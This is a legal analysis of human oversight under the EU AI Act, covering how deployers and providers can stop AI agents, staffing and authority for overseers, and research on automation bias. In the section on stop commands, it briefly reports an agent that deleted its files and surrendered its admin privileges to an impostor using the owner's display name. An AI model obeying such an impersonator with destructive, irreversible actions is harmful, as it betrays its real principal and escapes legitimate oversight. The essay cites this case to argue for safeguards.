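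| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use, because export controls cover only their acquisition |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects on outside systems, and possibly damaged logs |

Perez does not present these as a sequence, and he found no law that sets one. For the recruitment agent, it would make sense to cut the connections to email and calendars first. That would prevent new effects on applicants while keeping the program and its logs available, so the recruiter can find out what is unfinished.

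*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes a more basic criticism, arguing that Article 14(4) naively assumes that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that halting the agent or reversing its actions is technically feasible. The criticism is persuasive about reversal, since nobody can undo an email that an applicant has already read. It is less persuasive about halting. As Perez explains, a model that decides to send an email only produces a request, which an ordinary program with access to the mail account has to carry out. Whoever controls that access can withdraw it.

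The harder problem is that control of the access may be split among several companies. Perez points out that Article 25(4) of the Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, but does not specify what they owe each other when the system must stop. The provision may still help, because the agreement must cover the technical access and assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act, including Article 14. A provider could therefore insist that its suppliers support the stop function.

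Arguably, the stop must also reach the whole agent. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Commission's draft classification guidelines treat an agentic system as a whole when its provider claims an exemption from the high-risk rules. It would be odd to assess the agent as one system for that purpose and then accept a button that halts only part of it. However, the guidelines concern classification and do not settle what Article 14 requires.

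The provider's best option for actions that nobody can halt or undo is to require approval beforehand, which means knowing what the agent can do. Nannini and colleagues consider the provider's foundational task to be listing every external action the agent can take, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The provider could then mark each action as reversible or final. Nannini and colleagues also conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

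A stop command also needs protection against impostors. Perez reports that an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Checking identity takes time, which conflicts with the principle that one simple action should stop a machine. One compromise would be to let any member of the recruitment team pause the agent, but let only a verified overseer shut it down completely or delete anything.

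Records of past incidents suggest that AI agents often lack the technical means for a stop. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213 for analysis. In about 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible in principle but absent, technical capacity was mostly what was missing for agents and physical harms, while legal or institutional authority was mostly missing for informational, economic and societal harms. The incidents come from a voluntary database, so the figures do not show how often such failures occur across all AI use.

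Providers have had little official help with this. Nannini and colleagues found that the AI Office, the Commission's body for AI, had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026. The European Union's Digital Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the technologies an assessment body is competent to assess, and it adds no requirement on how to stop an agent.

### Does Article 14 apply to machinery?

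Article 14 does not apply directly to AI that is high-risk because it is a machine or a machine's safety component. It would have applied under the original Act, which listed machinery law in Section A of Annex I with other product laws to which the full high-risk rules apply. The Digital Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation to Section B. Under the amended Article 2(2), only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 generally apply to AI in Section B products. The first two cover classification and real-world testing, and the rest are mostly technical or final provisions.

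Parliament had wanted to move all the product laws in Section A to Section B. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that the legislators limited the change to machinery. A surgical robot that counts as a medical device will therefore still be subject to Article 14 from August 2028, unless the Commission uses its power to limit that requirement.

The matching requirements for machinery, due by August 2028, will go into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. They must reflect the relevant requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which includes Article 14, and give a consistent level of protection. The Commission does not have to copy the AI Act's wording, so the stop power for machines could be more specific.

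Until machinery law has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on harmonised standards under the AI Act to show that they meet the new requirements. They can do this for human oversight only once the Commission has cited a standard on the subject.

The robot arm will need a safe way to stop in any case. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), already sets separate requirements for normal and operational stops, whether or not the arm contains AI. The change also covers only AI that is high-risk because of the machine. If the company uses another AI system to evaluate the performance of workers beside the arm, that system is high-risk under Annex III, and Article 14 applies to it directly.

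The transfer to machinery law leaves out the AI Act's rules for deployers. The provisions that the Commission must reflect do not include Article 26, which requires a deployer to assign competent overseers and to suspend use of a system that it has reason to think presents a risk. For the robot arm, the company's duties to train its workers and keep the machine safe will come mainly from workplace safety law, while its duties for the screening tool will come from Article 26.

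## What must the deployer do so that overseers can use these powers?

Suppose the logistics company buys a screening tool that meets every requirement of Article 14. The recruiter can open any CV, change any result and pause the tool. Then her manager gives her 200 applications a day. Whether she can still use her powers depends mostly on her employer, whose duties are in Article 26.

### Instructions and staffing

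Article 26(1), as given on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires a deployer to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the provider's instructions for use. Those instructions include the oversight measures that the provider has left to the deployer, so the deployer must by law carry them out.

This can be expensive. Suppose the vendor's instructions call for a recruiter to read every CV that the tool rejects, and the tool rejects 150 of the 200 it receives in a day. At six minutes per CV, reading them takes 15 hours. If a recruiter works seven hours a day, the company needs more than two full-time recruiters for this task alone.

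Paragraph 3 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities, including staffing, but only for the purpose of implementing the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. The employer can therefore hire more recruiters, spread the campaign over more weeks or advertise fewer jobs at once, but it cannot decide that nobody will read the rejected CVs.

Vendors also have a commercial reason to ask for little, since every hour of compulsory reading makes the tool less attractive to buyers. If the instructions require only that the customer "review results regularly", the recruiter gets almost nothing from paragraph 1 and depends on paragraph 2, which applies regardless of the instructions.

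Paragraph 4 requires an employer that controls the input data to make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If the employer feeds the tool an outdated job description, the recruiter may spend her day correcting rejections that better input would have prevented.

### What authority means with 200 files a day

Paragraph 2 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the "necessary" competence, training, authority and support. The Act doesn't define any of these words. "Necessary" most naturally means necessary for the five abilities in Article 14(4), so the recruiter needs enough of each to understand the tool, notice its errors, and override or stop it.

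A job title does not determine whether an overseer has authority. The EU institutions' data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), treats as separate assumptions that human operators have the authority to decide and that they have suitable means of overriding the system. AP's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority, offers tools for judging when human intervention could be meaningful. It draws on guidelines, research and some court decisions, mainly about the GDPR, and also on Article 14. Until the Commission issues its guidance on deployers' duties, employers have little official material that addresses the question more directly.

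The recruiter's first problem is that reviewing 200 files in seven hours leaves about two minutes for each, including opening the file and recording the result. That may be enough time to confirm that an applicant lacks a required driving licence, but not to work out why the tool gave a low score to someone with eleven years of relevant experience.

A daily target makes this worse, even if no rule mentions overrides. If each override takes five extra minutes because she has to read the CV closely and write a short reason, ten overrides add 50 minutes. She could otherwise have processed about 24 files in that time. If the company expects 200 files a day and counts a shortfall against her, it penalises her for overriding. Some employers may penalise overrides more openly, for example by tying a bonus to how often recruiters agree with the tool.

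The company could count each override as several files toward the target, or replace the target with another measure, such as how many shortlisted applicants turn out to be suitable. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 prohibits quotas. The argument against this quota is that a person who loses pay or standing for using a power doesn't have the "necessary" authority and support to use it.

An internal approval requirement can also take away the overseer's authority, just as a veto built into the software would. If she must first ask an "AI quality team" that can refuse, she can only propose an override. The employer can ask the team for advice, or have it review overrides afterwards, without taking away her authority.

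Such reviews are worthwhile because recruiters can also override the tool for bad reasons. The law firm DLA Piper recommends that deployers record and analyse overrides and use patterns of disagreement to improve monitoring, training and the system itself. If thirty overrides in a month concern parental leave, the vendor needs to fix how the tool handles it. But if the manager used the same records to rank recruiters by how often they disagreed with the tool, recruiters would be less willing to override it.

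The competence and training requirements overlap with a more general duty in Article 4 of the Act, which has applied since February 2025. Article 4 covers "AI literacy", the skills and knowledge people need to use AI systems in an informed way. It originally required providers and deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not, to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, uses Article 4 to explain the competence that Article 26(2) requires.

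The legislators amended Article 4 in 2026, after the Commission had proposed replacing the companies' duty with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage such training. The logistics company must still train its recruiter despite the amendment, because Article 26(2) separately requires overseers to have the necessary competence and training. A general course on how AI works would not meet that requirement if nobody told her that this tool performs badly on foreign diplomas.

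### Who controls the causes of automation bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's division of responsibility does not match the psychology of automation bias. Article 14(4)(b) obliges the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, but Article 26, which covers deployers, does not mention it. The over-reliance occurs at the deployer's premises, and the research they review links it to many things the provider cannot control, including workload, tiredness, training, the social environment and whether people have to account for their decisions.

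The vendor controls the interface and the instructions. It can put the score below the CV instead of above it, and it can explain that people tend to rely too much on automated scores. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that vendors will treat their duty as only a duty to notify. The recruiter would then see a message about this tendency each morning but would still have two minutes to review each file.

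Laux and Ruschemeier find part of the answer in Article 26(2). They think "competence", "training" and "support" should be read together with Article 14. If the legislators thought automation bias important enough to name in the Act, then deployers should also have to make overseers aware of it, insofar as deployers control its causes. Laux and Ruschemeier claim only that this reading is plausible. An employer could object that the legislators knew about automation bias and chose to mention it only in the provider's article.

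Even if a court accepted their reading, awareness would not solve the recruiter's problem. As Laux and Ruschemeier point out, a lighter workload can make the bias less likely without making anyone more aware of it. They argue that oversight must be effective, and that if awareness proves insufficient, providers and deployers would have to take proportionate measures based on evidence. (How well training and lighter workloads work is a question for experiments.)

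The word "support" may offer a simpler way to reach the same result. An overseer who needs six minutes per file and gets two lacks necessary support, so on this reading an authority would not have to prove bias or anything else about her state of mind.

The split also makes it easy for each company to blame the other. If the recruiter accepts nearly every rejection, the vendor can blame the employer's quota and the employer can blame the vendor's interface. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that it remains unclear how to tell a breach of the provider's duty from a breach of the deployer's. To protect itself, an employer could ask the vendor before buying how many files an overseer can properly review in an hour, and put the answer in the contract.

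### The power to stop and the duty to suspend

Paragraph 5 requires the deployer to monitor the system on the basis of the instructions for use. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example, taken from Langer and colleagues, in which a provider treats a hiring tool as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The tool then selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the threshold.

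The recruiter has a reason to look further, but the number is not conclusive because, with so few applicants, one more invitation to a woman would make the rates equal. A tool can also pass the provider's test and still discriminate unlawfully. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the overseer does not have to accept the provider's statistical measure and should consider EU non-discrimination law instead.

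If monitoring gives the employer reason to consider that the tool may present a risk even when used according to the instructions, the employer must suspend its use. This duty is easy to confuse with the recruiter's power to stop the tool:

| | Power to stop | Duty to suspend |
|---|---|---|
| Provision | Article 14(4)(e) | Article 26(5) |
| Who acts | The overseer | The deployer |
| When | When she judges it necessary | When the deployer has reason to consider that the system may present a risk |
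| Further steps | None stated | Inform the provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority, without undue delay |
| Fine under the Act for not acting | None for an employee | Possible for the deployer |

Article 79(1) takes its definition of "risk" from EU product safety law, where it means a potential for harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable given the product's purpose, and applies it to health, safety and fundamental rights. One misread diploma calls for an override, but the case for suspension is much stronger when a tool systematically treats parental leave as unemployment, because the error will recur and mainly affects women.

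Suppose the recruiter finds twelve CVs with this error. She pauses the tool and tells her manager, who thinks the error is rare and wants to finish the campaign by Friday. The Act places the duty on the company and does not specify who inside it decides. The manager's disagreement does not release the company from that duty.

The threshold is also low. The company needs only "reason to consider" that the tool "may" present a risk, and twelve documented cases would very likely be enough. The manager could answer them with evidence, such as a test showing that the false gap does not change anyone's score. But if the manager restarts the tool only to meet a deadline, the company probably breaches Article 26(5), because a deadline is not evidence about the risk. The recruiter has no personal duty to notify the authority, although she may complain to it.

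It is less clear whether the manager may restart the tool at all, since Article 14 does not specify how long a stop lasts. The power to stop the tool would be worth little if any manager could undo it a minute later. But the employer is free to organise oversight, which suggests that it may give the restart decision to someone other than the overseer. The best arrangement would be a written rule that keeps the tool paused until a named person, with suitable competence and no stake in the campaign's deadline, has examined the problem. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, criticises both laws for giving too little detail on how human overseers fit into an organisation's governance, and this dispute is an example of the problems that can result.

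Oddly, the wording of the duty to suspend covers only risks that arise when the deployer follows the instructions, although a deployer that ignores them is already in breach of paragraph 1. The duty also has no exception for services that people depend on, which gives a benefits office another reason to have its manual procedure ready.

Under the Act, banks that comply with financial governance rules are treated as fulfilling the *monitoring* obligation. The sentence that establishes this does not mention suspension, so a bank with reason to think its credit-scoring system presents a risk should assume it must still suspend the system.

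Once harm has occurred, the deployer may also have to report a "serious incident". The Act's definition includes breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a screening tool could qualify. The deployer must immediately inform first the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Commission has issued draft guidance and a reporting template. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, these cover deadlines, corrective measures and overlap with other EU reporting rules.

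Paragraph 6 requires the deployer to keep the system's automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. For remote biometric identification, Article 12 expressly requires the logs to identify the people who verified a match, but it has no such express rule for recruiters' overrides. An employer that follows DLA Piper's advice may therefore need to keep its own record of overrides, which could later serve as evidence of how oversight worked.

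### Protection for overseers who use their powers

The manager in this example might respond to the stop by giving the recruiter a warning or moving her to another job. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly protects her, although EU law protects people in similar roles elsewhere. Under Article 38 of the GDPR, for example, a company may not dismiss or penalise its data protection officer for performing their tasks.

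The closest comparison is the Platform Work Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024), which covers companies that organise work through apps, such as food delivery and ride-hailing services. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that about 43 million people in the EU work this way, and that platforms use algorithms to hire them, assign their tasks, set their pay and dismiss them.

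Article 10 of the directive covers human oversight of these algorithms, and it fills several of the gaps in the AI Act:

- Platforms must have sufficient human resources for effective oversight. The AI Act mentions only "necessary support".
- Overseers must have the competence, training and authority they need, expressly including authority to override automated decisions.
- Overseers have protection from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for exercising their functions.
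- If oversight reveals a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, the platform must take the necessary steps to prevent such decisions in future. These may include changing the system or ending its use.

Once this protection is in national law, a recruiter at a delivery platform who overrides the rejection of a courier could rely on it, but the recruiter at the logistics company could not. The two might be using the same software, the second to fill a warehouse job, and nothing in the AI Act explains why their protection differs.

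So far, the directive has helped few overseers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, and Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, reports that only four did so in time. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, names Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania as the countries that acted in time. In the other member states, an overseer generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private platform. National courts there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot grant a protection that the law excludes.

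Other overseers have to look for protection in laws written for different purposes. Under Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 applies to people who report infringements of the Act. If the recruiter reasonably believes that her employer is unlawfully refusing to suspend the tool, she can report this through the company's reporting channel or to the competent authority. The employer may not retaliate, and if it dismisses her afterwards and she claims reprisal, it has to prove that it had another reason.

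This protects reporting, but most of the recruiter's work is overriding results. If her manager reprimands her for changing too many, this protection does not cover her, because she has not reported anything. A remark to her manager may not count as a report either, since the directive refers to designated channels, so she would be safer using one. Before December 2027, the company's failure to suspend use of the system does not infringe Article 26, because the article does not yet apply.

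Discrimination law can give overseers further protection against reprisals. In *Hakelbracht* (2019), a Belgian store manager wanted to hire a pregnant applicant and told her employer that rejecting someone for pregnancy was illegal. The employer later dismissed the manager. The Court of Justice held that EU law on sex equality protects employees who support a victim of discrimination, even informally. The recruiter could use this ruling if she suffered reprisals for defending an applicant whom the tool had marked down for parental leave, but not if she had overridden the tool because it could not read a two-column CV.

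The EU's 1989 workplace safety directive also protects an overseer of the robot arm. It lets workers take appropriate steps against serious and imminent danger when they cannot reach their superior, and the employer may not put them at a disadvantage for it unless they acted carelessly. This fits an emergency stop well, but it does not cover the slower harm of a faulty hiring tool.

National law on unfair dismissal may fill some of the remaining gap, but the rules vary by country and often give weaker protection to new employees. An employer that wants its overseers to use their powers should therefore promise in writing not to penalise overrides and stops made in good faith. Workers' representatives can ask for this promise when the employer informs them about the system. Article 26(7) requires an employer to inform them and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace.

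### Describing oversight before first use

Under the current text of Article 27, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, some deployers must also assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before using it. The duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, except for systems used in critical infrastructure. It also covers deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The logistics company does not have to do the assessment, but a city hospital that bought the same screening tool would.

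The hospital must describe how it will use the tool, for how long and how often, whom this could affect and what harm they might suffer. It must also describe how it will implement human oversight according to the instructions for use (point (e)) and what it will do if a risk occurs, including its internal governance and complaint procedures (point (f)). It must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results, and update the assessment if something changes.

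On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft questionnaire for this purpose. According to its announcement, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office drafted the questions with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The questions follow the structure of Article 27(1), so on oversight the hospital has to cover the matters in points (e) and (f). The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office is looking for deployers to test the draft on their own systems. Deployers will have to use the questionnaire once it is final.

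Specific answers are more useful to the authority. "A trained recruiter reviews all results" describes an oversight measure but gives little detail. The hospital could instead state that each recruiter handles 60 files a day, can reverse any result without approval, and can pause the tool until the head of compliance has examined the problem. If the hospital later raised the number of files to 200 a day, it would have to update the assessment.

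Article 27 is still weak in that the hospital has to notify the authority but does not need its approval. The hospital may also reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases, or rely on one carried out by the provider, who does not know how many files the hospital's recruiters will handle. The 2026 amendment lets the hospital include or refer to relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment. This saves work, but could lead it to copy a passage on data security into a section that should cover recruiters' workloads.

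### Fines

A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to providers that breach Article 14. For a group with a turnover of €2 billion, the limit is €60 million.

For smaller companies, the lower figure is the limit instead. Orrick explains that the 2026 amendment extended this kind of relief to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet total of up to €129 million. If the logistics company has 600 employees and a turnover of €120 million, its maximum fine is €3.6 million.

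These amounts are maximums, and authorities must consider circumstances such as how serious the breach was, how many people it affected and whether the company acted intentionally or negligently. The recruiter's report of twelve misread CVs could therefore count against her employer, because it would show that the company had reason to suspend the tool and would make it hard to call the failure to suspend it an innocent mistake.

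The €15 million maximum fine does not apply to breaches of Article 27 or the AI literacy duty, for which each member state sets its own penalties. Member states also decide how far authorities can fine public bodies. In a country that exempts them, the city hospital would risk no fine for leaving its recruiter with 200 files a day, although the authority could still order it to correct the problem.

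## How often do overseers follow wrong outputs, and what reduces it?

Even if an employer gives the recruiter time, training and full authority, she may accept a wrong rejection because it looks right to her. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises how researchers classify such mistakes. People make an error of commission when they follow incorrect advice, for example by rejecting the applicant whose parental leave the tool misread. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem that the tool did not flag, such as a forged diploma.

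Researchers can measure these errors in experiments because they know which outputs are wrong. Workplace records usually show only how often staff departed from the system's output, because nobody has established the right answer in each case.

### Experiments with doctors

Much of the evidence on experts comes from medicine. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. The AI improved their performance overall, but they abandoned a correct first judgement for wrong AI advice at a rate of about 7%. Earlier medical studies had found rates of 6% to 11%.

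In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave them 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

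The researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations given to half of the physicians. These physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered recommendations. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Both averages include the three cases where neither group saw inserted errors, so the effect on the three flawed cases was probably about twice as large. The researchers planted the errors themselves, so it matters little that the model, GPT-4o, is now out of date.

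Experience may make some experts less likely to follow wrong outputs. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable when they worked alone but only 23% when they saw the AI's finding. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with and without the AI's finding. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

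A larger experiment found that even very experienced radiologists were vulnerable to wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
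|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These large figures do not show how radiologists would perform with a real product. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI system was simulated. The radiologists also saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the gap combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones.

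In an experiment, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals each looked for a torn ligament in 200 knee scans, once with AI and once without. With the AI, their average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. Out of 8,000 diagnoses, the AI corrected 833 of their mistakes and misled them 132 times.

The AI misled clinicians in only 1.7% of all diagnoses, but it was wrong in only about 9% of them. When the AI was wrong and the clinician had been right without it, the clinician gave a wrong diagnosis with the AI about 24% of the time. The 24% figure is more useful than the 1.7% figure for judging oversight because it measures how often people fail when the system needs correcting.

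### Experiments with recruiters, lenders and civil servants

The experiment closest to the recruiter's job comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. Professionals who picked better performers earned more money.

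One group decided without AI. A second had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two AIs equally often. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that participants showed algorithm aversion (a tendency to reject automated advice), not automation bias. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) also reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

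The advice still changed who got the job or the loan. Participants who decided alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, and with the generic AI participants discriminated against women. A recruiter who often disagrees with her tool may therefore still pass on its bias, because even a weak influence can matter a great deal if it always favours the same group.

The experiment left out much of a real recruiter's situation, including a manager, a daily target and a CV to read. In later interviews, 13 participants described some of these pressures. They saw themselves as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and wanted more guidance on when to override an AI.

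Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc also did not find automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. They showed participants the same prediction and attributed it either to an algorithm or to a human expert. Participants, including the 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment, did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. This shows only that they did not trust the algorithm more than an expert, and people can also trust a human expert too much.

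One of the three experiments found a different problem, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. Participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggest the scandal had made the civil servants more alert.

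### What field records show

Three European public bodies have used risk or profiling tools whose results staff could change, and in each case staff rarely did so:

- Catalan prisons use RisCanvi to estimate the risk that inmates will reoffend. The newspaper *La Vanguardia* reported in 2021 that staff departed from its result in 3.2% of cases.
- Spanish police used VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who had reported violence by a partner would suffer it again. According to a 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation, officers kept the calculated level in about 95% of cases.
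- Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. The digital rights group Panoptykon found that counsellors changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. Poland abolished the system in 2019.

A low override rate doesn't prove automation bias, although these figures look like it. Suppose a screening tool gives wrong results for 30 of 1,000 applicants. A recruiter who overrides only those 30 results has an override rate of 3%. So does a colleague who accepts all 30 errors and overrides 30 correct results. One has to know which results were wrong to tell the two recruiters apart.

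In prisons and policing, later events cannot fully establish whether an output was wrong. If police protect a woman because VioGén rates her risk as high and her partner then leaves her alone, the rating may have been wrong, or the protection may have worked.

The rules can also keep the override rate low. VioGén let officers raise the calculated risk level but not lower it, so an officer who thought the level was too high could not record an override. Staff who fill in a risk questionnaire may also change answers until the score seems right, which leaves no disagreement in the records.

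Some staff don't change a result even when they know it is wrong. Panoptykon's explanations for the Polish figure included lack of time, fear of trouble with superiors, and belief in the computer's objectivity. Only the last is automation bias, so warnings about over-reliance won't help counsellors who are afraid of their superiors.

Still, a very low override rate needs an explanation. If the Polish counsellors had corrected every error, the profiling would have been right more than 99% of the time, which is hard to believe of a short questionnaire about people's job prospects.

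### Why people follow wrong outputs

Psychologists mostly explain automation bias as a problem of attention. Checking an output takes more effort than accepting it. People may stop looking for contrary evidence, or they may see it and still assume that the system is right.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a favourable view of AI. The effect of extra work supports the objection to requiring written reasons only for overrides.

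The evidence on time pressure is less clear. Rosbach and colleagues gave their pathologists limited time for half of the images. Under time pressure, the pathologists did not abandon correct judgements for wrong advice more often, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth, and they relied more on the AI in general. Other studies they cite differ on whether time pressure increases or reduces reliance on automation. In any case, two minutes per file is too little time for the recruiter.

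In the same experiment, experts with more professional experience relied less on the AI, as did those with more confidence in their unaided judgement. But experts who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so an overseer's certainty about an AI-assisted decision is poor evidence that she has checked it.

Accountability can reduce these errors, depending on what people are accountable for. In a laboratory study published in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer of these errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. A recruiter who has to answer only for the number of files she closes doesn't have the same incentive to be accurate.

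People also become less watchful after long experience with a reliable system. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people whose automated aid was constantly accurate made significantly more errors than people whose aid varied in accuracy.

This creates an awkward problem for the law, because making a tool more accurate can make its human overseer less effective. Suppose a tool is wrong about 100 of 1,000 applicants and the recruiter catches half of those errors, so 50 get through. The vendor then improves the tool until it is wrong about only 10. The recruiter now sees errors so rarely that she catches just one, and nine get through. Applicants are much better off, but the recruiter contributes almost nothing to their protection.

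### What reduces over-reliance?

Researchers recommend ways to stop overseers following wrong outputs more often than they test them. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, which surveys earlier reviews, found that those reviews mostly recommend countermeasures and do not pool evidence on whether the countermeasures work.

**Warnings.** Before the knee experiment, the researchers told the clinicians how accurate the AI was, showed them examples of its mistakes and stressed that they should not rely on it completely. The AI still misled them 132 times. All 20 of those interviewed afterwards denied that it had misled them. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the warning about discrimination did not make people follow the generic AI any less than the fair one. Neither experiment included a group that used the same AI without a warning, so the warnings may have helped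 a little, but they did not solve the problem.

The physicians in Pakistan had taken 20 hours of training and still followed planted errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

More encouragingly, Kahn and colleagues found that 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public from nine countries who were similar in age and education. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets learn about AI and high-stakes decisions, but they also differ from the public in other ways, such as having chosen a military career. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the training made the difference.

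**Explanations.** Many vendors show why a tool gave a certain score, but this has been disappointing as a way to help people catch errors. In a 2023 trial, described by an outside expert quoted in MDedge, explanations did not significantly reduce the harm that systematically biased AI did to clinicians' accuracy. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when they make checking the output easier than doing the task alone. For example, "Low score: weak career continuity" sounds plausible but gives the recruiter little information, while "Gap found: March 2021 to March 2023", with a link to that line of the CV, lets her see the mistake in seconds.

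**Deciding before seeing the output** has better experimental support. Zana Buçinca and colleagues showed in 2021 that "cognitive forcing", such as asking people for their own answer before showing the AI's, reduced over-reliance compared with adding explanations. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a vendor that relies on satisfaction surveys may remove them.

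People who decide before seeing a tool's output can still be misled by it. The pathologists had formed their own judgements two weeks earlier, but still changed some of them after receiving wrong advice. Deciding first also takes time. If the recruiter has to assess all 400 applicants before seeing any scores, the tool saves her little work. The employer could instead hide the scores for a random sample of 40 until she has assessed them. This would give her practice at judging for herself and show how often she changes her mind after seeing the scores.

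**Withholding doubtful outputs.** In the knee experiment, there was a range of AI scores in which the AI was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them. Hiding the AI's diagnosis in that range would reduce automation bias by an estimated 41.7%. The experiment did not test this, and the estimate assumes that clinicians would decide as they had when working alone. Another simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, suggests that withholding outputs helps when the person performs better than the system, but that people do best seeing all of the system's predictions when it performs better than they do.

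**Seeded errors.** An employer can insert cases with a known mistake and tell the overseer afterwards whether she caught it. Airport security software similarly projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags. The finding that people are more watchful with less consistent systems suggests this could help. But the radiologists saw 12 wrong suggestions in 40 and still followed many of them, so exposure to errors may do little unless people also learn that they missed them. In recruitment, the planted cases should be fictitious applicants, so that no real applicant misses out on a job because of the test.

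Recruitment has received less attention. *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI-based preselection of applicants, found that how thoroughly people verified the AI's output affected the quality of their decisions. It also offers early evidence that the employer's organisation and the software's design matter. This fits the other results, since the most promising measures change how people work rather than relying only on instructions to be careful.

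### What this means for a duty to "remain aware"

The provider's duty to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias might achieve little if read literally. The clinicians in the knee experiment had heard about the risk in advance and probably understood it, but they did not recognise the bias in their own decisions.

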